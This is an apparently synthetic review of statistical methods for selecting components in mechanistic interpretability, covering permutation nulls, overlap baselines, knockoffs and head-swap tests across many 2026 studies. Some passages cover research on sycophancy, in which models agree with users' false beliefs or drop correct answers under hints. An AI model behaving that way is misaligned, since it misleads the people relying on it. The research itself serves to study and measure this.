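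The ranking of heads is therefore stable but, as with MathNeuro's weights, this does not show that the heads are specific to the task, because all the seeds used the same scoring method and the same method of altering sequences for comparison. Pomerants and colleagues altered the sequences in a different way and recovered 83% of the neurons they had selected. Changing something that all the seeds share is a more informative test of specificity than running several more seeds.

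The rule for combining results mattered much more for neurons than for heads. In ESM-3, 9,461 neurons were selected with at least one seed and 3,394 with at least four. In a second model, ESM-C, the numbers were 19,233 and 3,510, so keeping every neuron selected with any seed would have made the list more than five times as long as requiring four seeds.

### The union of two criteria

When researchers accept components that meet either of two criteria, the pass rate is at least as high as under the more lenient criterion alone, so adding a strict criterion as an alternative cannot shorten the list of accepted components.

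In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) selected "safety neurons" using a union of two criteria. They subtracted each neuron's average activation on harmless queries from its average on harmful ones. They kept the neuron if this difference was more than two standard deviations above the mean for its layer, or if its Cohen's d was above 1. Cohen's d is the same difference divided by the standard deviation of the neuron's own activations across queries.

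If the labels were shuffled, Cohen's d would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 with 100 queries of each kind, so almost no neurons would pass the cutoff of 1. The other criterion, a standard-deviation cutoff like SEAL's, would still select about 2.3% of neurons if the differences were normally distributed. Accepting neurons that meet either criterion would therefore also select about 2.3%, whereas requiring both would select almost none.

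Liang and colleagues added Cohen's d because a single query can produce a large average difference. Suppose a neuron is inactive on every query except one of the 100 harmful ones. Its Cohen's d is about 0.14 however strongly it responds to that query, so it fails this criterion. But it can still pass the criterion for average difference, in which case the union includes it. The paper's main text describes the selected neurons as meeting both criteria, which would exclude this neuron, but the formula in its appendix requires only one.

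Editing the selected neurons did make models safer. In Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced the share of harmful queries that received unsafe answers from 28.3% to 17.5%. Editing neurons selected with a probe instead reduced the share to 14.9%, so the benefit does not depend on this particular selection rule.

### An average that depends on one prompt

Averaging over prompts is also a rule for combining results, and one prompt can determine the outcome. If a head lowers a score by 0.1 on 99 prompts and raises it by 20 on one other, its average effect is about +0.1. The head passes the rule "average effect above zero", although it lowers the score on 99% of prompts and its median effect is −0.1.

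Rare extreme values matter even more for top-k lists. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 heads on 100 prompts, and the effects are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest average would normally be about 0.32. If one in every 10,000 measurements is an outlier of +50, about ten heads will have an average near 0.5 because of a single prompt each, and they will fill most of the top ten places.

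Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such effects vary between prompts in circuits, which are sets of connections between components that researchers select to explain a behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the mean effect. When they used a fast approximation instead of measuring the effect exactly, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

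They also compared circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct built from the sum of the scores, which gives the same order as the mean, with circuits built from the median. The choice made little difference for subject–verb agreement, where the overlap they report implies that all 21 connections in the median circuit were among the 25 in the sum circuit. For indirect object identification, in which the model must work out which of two people is receiving something, the circuits had six and seven connections and shared only two. Neither circuit was a good explanation, because both gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of inputs.

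### Larger than every control

Some researchers measure a component's effect on a target task and several control tasks, and keep it if the target effect is the largest. Subtracting the largest control effect and keeping the components with a positive remainder is the same rule. If the target and m controls are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest effect, so the pass rate is

1 / (m + 1)

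With one control, half of the components pass by chance. With four, 20% pass, or 200 heads in a model with 1,000. Lowering the pass rate to 5% takes 19 controls.

The formula also requires all the effects to be equally noisy. If a researcher has only a ninth as many prompts for the target as for each control, the target effect is three times as noisy. With four controls and normal noise, the pass rate is then about 37% instead of 20%. As the target becomes noisier, the rate approaches 50% for any number of controls. Using the same number of prompts for every task helps, but tasks whose effects vary more may need extra prompts.

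### Choices made by researchers

Researchers who try several scores or cutoffs and report the one that works are using an any-of-m rule, even if their paper describes only one analysis. They can correct for this by including the same choices when they calculate chance results.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) applied two tests to 192 attention heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. The first scored how strongly each head attends to matching words in English sentences. For the second, Bektursun attached small trainable layers to this part of the model, trained them on four tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits, and removed each head in turn. Four of the heads whose removal did the most damage were also among the top 38 for matching words. The probability that four randomly chosen heads would all be in the top 38 is 0.0013.

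Bektursun then shuffled the scores 10,000 times, allowing for different choices of score and cutoff.

| Choices allowed for | Chance probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0013 |
| Best of three scores | 0.0013 |
| Best of three cutoffs (top 30, 38 or 50) | 0.0037 |
| Both | 0.0133 |

The probability rose tenfold but remained below 0.05. The value in the second row is surprisingly low, since three unrelated scores should give about 0.004. The value in the last row is close to the 0.0125 expected from three unrelated scores with the widest cutoff.

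These shuffles, however, leave out one of the five distinct heads found by taking the two most damaging heads in each task. That head ranked only 114th for matching words. Bektursun reports that the probability of at least four out of five being in the top 38 is 0.006. Allowing for three unrelated scores and the same three cutoffs raises it to about 0.05. The true figure may be lower, since related scores give fewer separate chances of success. The overlap is still suggestive, but much weaker evidence than 0.0013 implies.

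Researchers can also change the rule for success after seeing a result. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) disclose several such changes in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied why models abandon a correct answer when a prompt hints at a wrong one, and found that a final stage of reinforcement learning usually made models more likely to do this. They then swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after that stage. In the Tulu and OLMo model families, the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's susceptibility to suggested answers.

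As controls, Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns in random sets of six layers. They had decided in advance that the middle layers should have more than twice the effect of the strongest control. Tulu failed this test because two random sets had effects of 63% to 74%. Both sets included layer 17, which contains an important head for this behaviour. They then drew new controls that excluded layer 17, and all 80 results were below 30%, their limit for counting an effect as absent. The new controls support the narrower conclusion that, in Tulu, the effect is confined to a region that includes layer 17 as well as the middle layers.

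They changed another rule when they tested two more kinds of hint. They had required both random controls in each comparison to stay below 30%, but one reached 47%. Before running a larger set of controls, they changed the rule to require that at least 90% of control results stay below 30%. In the larger set, 45 of 48 (94%) did.

The new rule has a good statistical basis. If each result independently had a 6% chance of exceeding the limit, at least one of 48 would do so about 95% of the time, so requiring every control to pass would penalize researchers for running more of them. But the researchers chose the 90% figure after seeing a failure, so meeting it is less convincing. The effect sizes are more informative. The middle layers moved susceptibility by 48% to 78% of the difference, so their weakest result was barely above the strongest control.

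Gupta and colleagues list 13 rules that they set in advance and did not meet. They kept the rules in a project log without external timestamps, so readers have to trust the dates but can still see which conclusions depend on a revised rule.

### How much circuits vary

Several studies have measured how much a selection changes when researchers vary the data or the analysis. Méloux and colleagues did this for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three simple language tasks. They created 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement (bootstrap resampling) and searched for a circuit in each. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts.

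| Variation in the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections if their Jaccard index is 0.561, and about 89% if it is 0.8. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples.

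Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because averages over bootstrap samples and over new datasets of the same size should vary by about the same amount. The gap may reflect differences in dataset size or in how the experiments were run. The paraphrasing experiment also left out subject–verb agreement.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis much more widely, to see whether two competent auditors would give the same explanation of a model. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task and varied seven kinds of choice in combination, including the scoring method, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit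 into a claim about how many components it involved and whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers.

Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was a widely distributed circuit in early layers (41.1% of combinations), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%). The combinations produced nine different claims, so an analyst could have found defensible settings to support whichever one they preferred. The median Jaccard index between circuits was only 0.04.

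Mahale also calculated how often analysts would disagree if they all made the same choice on one point.

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

The seed determined which prompts the analysis used but had almost no effect on how often the claims differed, so checking a claim across several seeds would miss nearly all of this disagreement. Circuit size had the largest effect, but it results from the other choices, so analysts would have to impose a size.

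Claims differed less often between discovered circuits than between random ones, so the disagreement does not mean that the discovered circuits are random. Among circuits of the same size, claims differed in 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42.3% of pairs of random ones. For circuits of 20 to 200 connections, the rates were 34% to 58% for discovered circuits and 64% to 73% for random ones. The study covers only one model and one task, and its threshold rule rejected some metrics' circuits far more often than others', so the exact percentages may not generalize.

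Different circuits might still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in five Pythia models. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits using common, rare and mixed tokens, with three independent samples for each condition. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

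One recommendation is to run the search several times and keep the connections that most runs select. With only three runs, this is a fairly weak filter. If three random circuits each contained 12.2% of a model's connections, as one circuit for Pythia-160m did, about 4% of all connections would appear in at least two of them. The performance of the shared connections is therefore better evidence than the agreement between runs.

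Mahale tested whether the circuits for indirect object identification were interchangeable too, and found they were not. Two circuits got the same examples right hardly more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But accuracy was only 51% at one end of the range of circuit sizes, so many of these circuits barely performed the task.

The search methods may explain part of the difference. Mahale used methods that score each connection separately, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues removed connections one at a time and checked the effect on the remaining circuit. When they tried one of the methods that score connections separately at the same circuit sizes, it recovered only 2% to 15% of the original accuracy in their larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for their own method. Combining several runs is more likely to identify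 useful connections if each run produces a working circuit.

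## How should a permutation null for component selection be built?

A permutation null should repeat every step the researchers took to reach their result and shuffle only what would be interchangeable if there were nothing to find. Most of the pass rates calculated so far assume that scores are normal or independent, which is rarely true of real components. Shuffling avoids those assumptions, but it is valid only if the shuffled elements are interchangeable under the null.

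### The procedure

1. Decide what would be exchangeable if there were nothing to find, such as the labels "target" and "control".
2. Shuffle it.
3. Repeat the whole selection on the shuffled data, including the scoring, the cutoffs and any tuning.
4. Record the same final statistic as in the real analysis.
5. Do this R times and count the number of shuffles, b, that do at least as well as the real data.

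The p-value is then

p = (1 + b) / (R + 1)

If 24 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real result, p is 25/1,000, or 0.025. The formula adds 1 to both counts because, under the null, the real arrangement is as likely as any shuffle. With R shuffles, the p-value therefore can't fall below 1/(R + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. A p-value at this minimum means that no shuffle matched the real result, but it doesn't show how far short the shuffles fell.

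The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be, and this limit matters most when researchers test components separately. If they test 1,024 heads with a Bonferroni correction, a head is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,024, which requires at least 20,479 shuffles. With a max-statistic threshold, a few hundred shuffles are usually enough.

The test statistic has to vary between permutations, so the length of a top-20 list won't work because it is always 20. Researchers could instead compare the average score of the selected heads, or the effect of ablating them.

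The shuffle must also keep related prompts together. Suppose a dataset has 50 target questions and 50 control questions, each in 20 paraphrases, and a head responds identically to all paraphrases of a question. Shuffling the 2,000 prompts individually treats them as 2,000 independent observations, although there are only 100. The differences between target and control in the shuffled data would then be too small by a factor of about √20 ≈ 4.5, and ordinary noise in the real data would look highly significant. Shuffling whole questions avoids this.

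### Shuffling only after selection

Component selection should be repeated for each shuffle of the labels. Selecting the components once and then shuffling the labels for those components only gives a false null, because only the real scores benefited from selection.

Suppose that 1,000 heads have independent scores that are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher keeps the 20 highest. These average about 2.4. If the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels and rescores the same 20 heads, their average will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.22. No shuffle will come close to 2.4, so the p-value will be as small as the test allows, even though the scores are noise. If the researcher instead selects a new top 20 after each shuffle, those heads will also average about 2.4, and the p-value will be below 0.05 only about 5% of the time.

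The same applies to every other choice that depended on the data, such as the best of several cutoffs.

Keeping the list of selected heads fixed is valid if the researcher selects the heads on one set of prompts and shuffles the labels on another, independent set. The noise that helped a head get selected does not carry over to the second set, so it does not inflate the real scores relative to the shuffled ones. A fixed list tests whether those particular heads carry information about the target, whereas repeating the selection for each shuffle tests whether the whole procedure finds more than it would in noise.

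### A search repeated 99 times

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used the full procedure to test an elaborate search for the heads that make Pythia-410M respond to the balance of evidence in a prompt. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, followed by 50 As. The model then chooses between two words, "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The "count effect" is the change in the model's preference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

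Li and colleagues first rank the model's 384 heads by their estimated contribution to the count effect, then intervene on the top 192 one at a time and keep 48. They then build a set by repeatedly adding whichever head raises its score most, up to 12 heads. Half of the score is the share of the count effect that disappears when they zero the heads' outputs. The other half measures how well replacing those outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite count reproduces the effect. They keep the first set that scores at least 0.85 on removal and 0.70 on replacement, or all 12 heads if none does.

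The null hypothesis is that the labels "50 Bs" and "150 Bs" are exchangeable within each matched pair of prompts. In each of 99 shuffles, Li and colleagues swapped the labels of each pair with probability one half, then repeated the ranking, screening, search and stopping rule. They used separate prompts for selection and evaluation and shuffled the labels in both. A single run evaluates roughly 700 heads or sets of heads across its stages, so 99 shuffles require about 70,000 evaluations. This amount of computation is probably the main reason researchers are tempted to shuffle only after selection.

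They also had to change the statistic. The usual scores are fractions of the count effect, which shuffling brings close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero gives erratic results. They therefore compared the absolute reductions. The real search scored 2.69 and no shuffle matched it, so the p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with so few shuffles. The 95% interval for the true probability of a match extends up to 3.7%.

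Li and colleagues studied four ways of ordering the symbols but tested only the one in which the order is random. The other three use a fixed order, such as all the Bs first, so each allows only one distinct pair of prompts, however often the researchers repeat it. Swapping the labels of a single pair changes only the sign of the count effect. Li and colleagues therefore required at least eight distinct pairs for both selection and evaluation, and gave no p-value otherwise.

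A minimum of this kind is sensible because n pairs allow only 2ⁿ patterns of swaps, and half of these are mirror images of the other half. For a statistic that depends only on the size of an effect, five pairs in a single dataset give 16 distinct results, and eight pairs give 128. With five pairs, the p-value therefore cannot fall below about 0.06.

The result is strong evidence against the null, but weaker evidence for these particular heads than it seems. The statistic can't exceed the count effect in the evaluation data, which was about 3.2 in another run of the experiment. If the 96 evaluation pairs are all distinct and have similar effects, shuffling their labels would typically reduce that effect to about 0.3. Heads responsible for only 40% of the count effect would therefore also have beaten nearly every shuffle. Li and colleagues say that rejecting this null does not prove the mechanism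 unique. Better evidence for these heads is that ablating them removed 87% of the count effect, compared with 7% for random heads from the same layers.

### Overlap between two lists

Researchers often argue that two behaviours share a mechanism because the same components appear on both lists. If each list contains K of a model's N heads and the lists are unrelated, each head on the first list has a K/N chance of being on the second. The expected overlap is therefore

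K × K/N = K²/N

Pandey (2026) used this baseline in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. One list had the heads whose outputs changed most when a user proposed a wrong answer instead of a right one, and the other had the heads whose outputs changed most between true and false statements, which Pandey calls the lying task. The two tasks used different facts. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, each list had 15 heads, so the expected overlap was 15 × 15/208, or about 1.08 heads, but the lists shared 13. Across twelve models, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads.

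K²/N underestimates the overlap expected by chance if important heads cluster in certain layers. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers of eight heads. If both lists took five heads from each of the same three layers, the expected overlap would be 3 × 5²/8, or about 9.4, even if the heads were chosen at random within each layer. Pandey therefore shuffled heads only within their own layers, which preserves the number that each list takes from each layer. In all eight models tested this way, including Gemma-2-2B, the p-value was below 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles allow, so neither chance nor clustering in layers explains the overlap.

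Rejecting this null does not show that the shared heads specialize in detecting falsehoods, because unrelated tasks share heads too. When Pandey replaced the lying task with one that involved no judgement of correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 of 15 heads to 5. Two random lists would share five or more heads only about 0.2% of the time, so even this overlap would count as significant. That drop is therefore more informative than comparing 13 with the 1.08 heads expected by chance.

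Part of the remaining overlap may come from the score, which measures the size of the change in a head's output, so heads with large outputs could rank highly on any task. Pandey also ranked heads by how much the model's answer changed when each head's output was replaced with its output from a prompt with the correct answer. With this ranking, the top-15 lists shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but a much smaller share than the 21 of 32 heads shared in that model under the original score. A stricter overlap null would shuffle only among heads in the same layer with outputs of similar size.

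Interventions support the claim that the shared heads matter. Zeroing all 13 in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%).

*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) shows how much matching by layer can change the baseline. Das looked for heads that audio language models use to keep track of who is speaking, and asked whether the models inherit these heads from the text models they are built on. In each audio model, Das ranked heads by how much their attention to the recording shifted toward whichever speaker the question was about. Das then ranked the heads of the corresponding text model, or a close relative, on a written version of the task. The table compares the two top-100 lists. The K²/N column is calculated from the formula, and the matched baseline comes from random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as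 the real list.

| Audio model | Heads in model | K²/N | Expected overlap, layers matched | 95th percentile | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1,024 | 9.8 | 24.5 | 30 | 66 |
| Ultravox | 1,024 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 26 | 71 |
| SALMONN | 1,600 | 6.3 | 19.5 | 25 | 74 |

Matching the layers doubles or triples the expected overlap, but the actual overlap is still far higher. When Das repeated the ranking for Ultravox on different recordings, 94 of the 100 heads were the same. That is the highest overlap one could hope for, and an overlap of 71 is about three quarters of it.

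Das then biased the attention of the heads chosen from the text models, this time in the audio models, towards one speaker's part of the recording. This made the audio models describe that speaker on 81% to 95% of trials, although no audio was used to select the heads. The overlap therefore reflects something the models can use, not just similar rankings.

### Shuffling groups instead of components

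When a claim is about groups of tasks, researchers should shuffle the tasks among the groups. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use different neurons for different kinds of thinking. They assigned 46 tasks to four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In each of six models, they listed the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each task. The average Jaccard index between two tasks' lists was 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they didn't.

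Han and colleagues tested the claim by keeping every task's neurons fixed and shuffling the domain labels over the tasks. If the domains were arbitrary, shuffled labels would often produce a gap as large as the real one. None of the 10,000 shuffles did, so the p-value was below 0.0001. Comparing the overlaps with those of random lists of neurons would not test the claim, because even tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as two random lists would. Two random lists that each contained 0.1% of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05%.

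This null assumes the 46 tasks are exchangeable, which is only partly true. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, and eight of the formal tasks are variations on two types of arithmetic problem. Shuffling separates these similar tasks, which lowers the overlap within the shuffled groups. Some of the gap between the real and shuffled groups could therefore come from format. Keeping each set of similar tasks together when shuffling would be a stricter test.

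Other results make it unlikely that format explains everything. Han and colleagues found that the overlap carried information beyond the similarity of the prompts' meanings. In GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, the analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues also replaced the activations of each task's top neurons with those from a version of the problem that has a different answer. This lowered accuracy by 25.9% on average for other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains.

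### When the shuffled elements are not exchangeable

A correctly run permutation test can still be misleading, because the shuffle may destroy structure unrelated to the target. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) ranks layers for steering with a test that probably has this problem.

Their method makes a model express a concept, such as a fear of marriage. It finds the steering vectors using prompts with and without a prefix like "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". To rank the layers, it takes a token near the end of each prompt and measures each head's attention from that token to the prefix. It then shuffles the attention weights over the earlier token positions 500 times and counts the head as significant if its real attention to the prefix exceeds the shuffled values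 at a threshold of 0.01. A layer's score is based on how often this happens across its heads and the prompts.

The shuffle assumes that, without the concept, attention is equally likely to fall on any position. But many heads favour recent tokens, punctuation or the beginning of a prompt, whatever the text is about. Davarmanesh and colleagues exclude the first token from the shuffle because it attracts attention in any text, but this does not remove the other patterns. A head that always attends to the opening sentence would pass even if the prefix were unrelated to the concept.

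The test also depends on how widely a head spreads its attention. Suppose the prefix occupies 15 of 40 eligible positions, and a head divides all its attention equally among a few tokens in the prefix. The p-value is then the chance that shuffling puts all of these attention weights inside the prefix.

| Prefix tokens that receive attention | Expected p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
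| 3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.005 |

A head that attends only to "afraid" and "marriage" would fail the test, while one that attends equally to any five words of the prefix would pass. A better null would use neutral prefixes of the same length in the same place, and swap the labels "concept" and "neutral" within pairs of otherwise identical prompts. The paper also computes p-values as b/R instead of (1 + b)/(R + 1), but this makes little difference by comparison. With 500 shuffles, it would raise the maximum false-positive rate of an otherwise valid test from 1% to 1.2%.

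The layer ranking can still be useful without valid p-values, as long as it puts the best layers for steering near the top. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested this separately by steering either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring layers for 25 concepts, varying the number of layers. The highest-scoring layers generally worked much better. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the middle layers had the highest scores and the first and last few had scores near zero, so simply choosing layers starting from the middle might have worked as well.

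Steering all the layers worked best in that model. The main result, a success rate of about 95% on 512 concepts, came from steering every layer except the first, so it does not depend on the permutation test.

### A ratio that fell to one

Shuffling can also reveal that the input has lost the information a method needs. Das investigated a negative result in Gandikota and Bau's *Gaze Heads* (2026), which looked for heads that attend to whichever panel of a comic strip a model is describing. Steering such heads in Bunny, a vision-language model, succeeded on only 8.3% of trials, while guessing among six panels would succeed on 16.7%.

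Das measured how strongly the top-ranked heads concentrated their attention on the relevant panel, then divided this by the same measure with shuffled panel labels. A ratio of 1 means the real labels give no more concentration than shuffled ones. With the six panels side by side, the ratio in Bunny was 1.733, and steering succeeded on 37% to 38% of trials, depending on how Das ranked the heads.

Das then cropped the image to its centre, as some image-processing software does automatically. This left parts of only two panels visible. The ratios fell to 0.998 and 0.987, and steering succeeded on 14% to 16% of trials, close to chance.

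The crop also shows that the ratio does not always exceed 1, which makes the original 1.733 more credible. Das still considers that value fairly weak evidence, since the same ratio was several times higher in another model. The ratio doesn't show how much the shuffled results vary, so it cannot replace a p-value. Das could not establish whether Gandikota and Bau's images were cropped the same way, but did establish that such a crop would be enough to make the heads seem absent.

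### Knockoffs

Permutation tests usually limit the chance of a false positive, either for a whole selection or, with a max-statistic threshold, for any component on the list. Researchers who expect to find many components may prefer to limit the expected share of false discoveries instead. Knockoffs are one way to do this. For each candidate, researchers generate an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other candidates but contains no additional information about the labels, then check whether the original predicts the labels better than its copy.

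Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to latents from a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M. The goal was to find latents that help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, generated a knockoff for each, and trained a classifier on all 1,024 variables using 4,096 sentences. The training penalized large weights, so that only useful variables would get them. Each latent's score is

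W(j) = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent adds no information, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the method selects every latent that scores at least t, where t is the smallest cutoff that satisfies

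(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

With q set to 10%, the cutoff was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 10%. Keeping every latent with a positive score would have selected 332.

Unlike a quota, this rule can select no latents. The numerator is always at least 1, so with q at 10% the rule selects either none or at least ten. If no latent carried any information about sentiment, the rule should select none at least 90% of the time. Its selection of 129 latents is therefore evidence that many latents predict sentiment, provided the knockoffs are good copies.

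That condition probably doesn't hold here. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents were normally distributed, but latents are typically zero on many inputs and never negative. The latent with the third-highest score was active only 5.2% of the time. A normally distributed copy cannot reproduce this pattern, so the 10% limit is approximate at best. Shuffling the sentiment labels and repeating the whole procedure, with new knockoffs each time, would show how often the rule selects latents when the labels are unrelated to them.

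Some of the 75% of latents that were not selected may also be informative, although Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations. The method limits false discoveries, not missed ones, and it tests whether a latent adds information beyond all the others. In the toy model with two nodes that both copy the input, neither node adds anything once the other is known, so both would count as uninformative. Enkhbayar also interprets latents with strongly negative scores as misleading, although the method assumes that uninformative latents will produce some negative scores by chance.

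## Do the selected components work better than others swapped in?

Selected components often work better than random ones, but the advantage can disappear when researchers tune the intervention separately for each set. A component swap tests the component null directly. Researchers replace the selected set with other sets of the same size, keep the type and strength of the intervention the same, and compare the effects. If the selected set beats all R random sets, its p-value is 1/(R + 1), as in the permutation tests above.

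The result of a swap can depend on which components researchers allow as replacements and whether they refit the intervention to each new set. Refitting matters because many interventions include values estimated from the components themselves, such as the direction in which to steer each head.

### Truthfulness edits at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch applied the swap to Inference-Time Intervention. In Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, they steered the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose truthfulness probes were most accurate. For comparison, they also steered 16 random sets of 16 heads, calculating the directions in the same way and trying a range of strengths.

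Steering the selected heads gave a much higher score for combined truthfulness and informativeness than steering random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. The reported p-value is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Ranking the selected heads against 16 random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06, so the reported value must come from another kind of test.

However, the same activations determined both which heads to steer and how to steer them. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate, and its steering direction, the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers, will be mostly noise. The random heads might therefore have failed because their steering directions were poor.

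To rule this out, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Their edit adds the following vector to the residual stream in each affected layer:

⟨a, o⟩ W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W is the matrix that converts them into an addition to the stream. The vector b is the change to the heads' outputs and is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The product ⟨a, o⟩ sets the strength of the edit for each token. Training on 6,560 pairs of answers adjusted a and b to make true answers more likely relative to false ones, up to a fixed margin. The same kind of edit, trained on all the heads, served as a benchmark for the best achievable result.

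| Heads edited | Original steering method | Optimized edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 with the most accurate probes | clear improvement | about as good as editing all heads |
| 16 random heads | often no noticeable effect | often as good as the selected heads |
| 1 random head | not tested | 5 of 24 as good as editing all heads |

The random sets of 16 were the same ones that had failed with the original method. None of the five successful single heads had high probe accuracy.

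If the 24 single heads were a representative sample, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well, with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 410. A random set of 16 would then include at least one of them about 98% of the time, which may be why the random sets did so well. Location still made some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short of the benchmark, but a head could be a good place for the edit without having an accurate probe.

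The single-head edit restricts b to the chosen head but does not restrict a, so the strength of the edit can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Wang and Veitch mention that the strength could be held constant, but they let it vary because they wanted the best edit available at each location. A constant strength would have been a stricter test of whether one head is enough.

The probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model assigns to given answers rather than the text it generates. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be more related to the information stored in the model than to how it generates text, but they do not consider the result rigorous evidence.

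### What an optimized edit can show

Later layers respond to the total in the residual stream, whichever head supplied it. If adding a certain vector would make the model more truthful, training can often make an unrelated head add a similar one. Success therefore shows that a head can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses the head for it. However, a single head in Alpaca-7B can write in only 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, which may be why most single heads fell short.

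The two versions of the swap measure different things. Let E(S, e) be the effect of applying edit e to the selected set S, and let R be a random set. With a fixed recipe for calculating the edit, the comparison is

E(S, recipe for S) − E(R, recipe for R)

With optimized edits, it is

max E(S, e) − max E(R, e)

where each maximum is over all the edits allowed at that set. The first difference can be positive just because the recipe suits the selected heads. The second removes this advantage, but training may also compensate for real differences in what the heads do.

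The first comparison is the relevant one for someone who wants to use Inference-Time Intervention, and the selected heads performed clearly better in it. A claim that the model's truthfulness resides in those heads needs other evidence. Ablation is better suited to testing that claim, because replacing a head's output with its average leaves nothing to optimize. The effect depends on what the head was already contributing, although redundant heads can hide that contribution.

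The choice of heads can still matter when the edit is optimized. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) selected 3% to 10% of a model's heads and trained a vector to add to the output of each. They found that heads selected for a task could give better performance than heads selected for a different task. Their method chooses heads by how useful they are for training, whereas Wang and Veitch chose them by probe accuracy. The added vectors are also constant, so they are less able to compensate for a poor location. Either difference could explain why selection mattered more in *LoFiT*.

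### Changing a fact in a different layer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues had earlier found a similar mismatch for factual knowledge, with layers as the components. They asked whether the layer that appears to store a fact is the best place to change it. They studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on 652 facts that it completed correctly.

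To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They first ran a prompt such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and recorded the probability of "Spain". They then added noise to the vectors for the university's name, which made the correct answer much less likely. Finally, they restored the original feed-forward outputs at one token in a band of five layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

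tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

The value for each layer is the largest effect over all tokens. A value of 1 means that restoring this part of the computation fully recovered the answer.

They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the feed-forward weights of one layer, to make the model give a false answer such as "Sweden". They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. They repeated this in nine layers, keeping the fact and the method the same.

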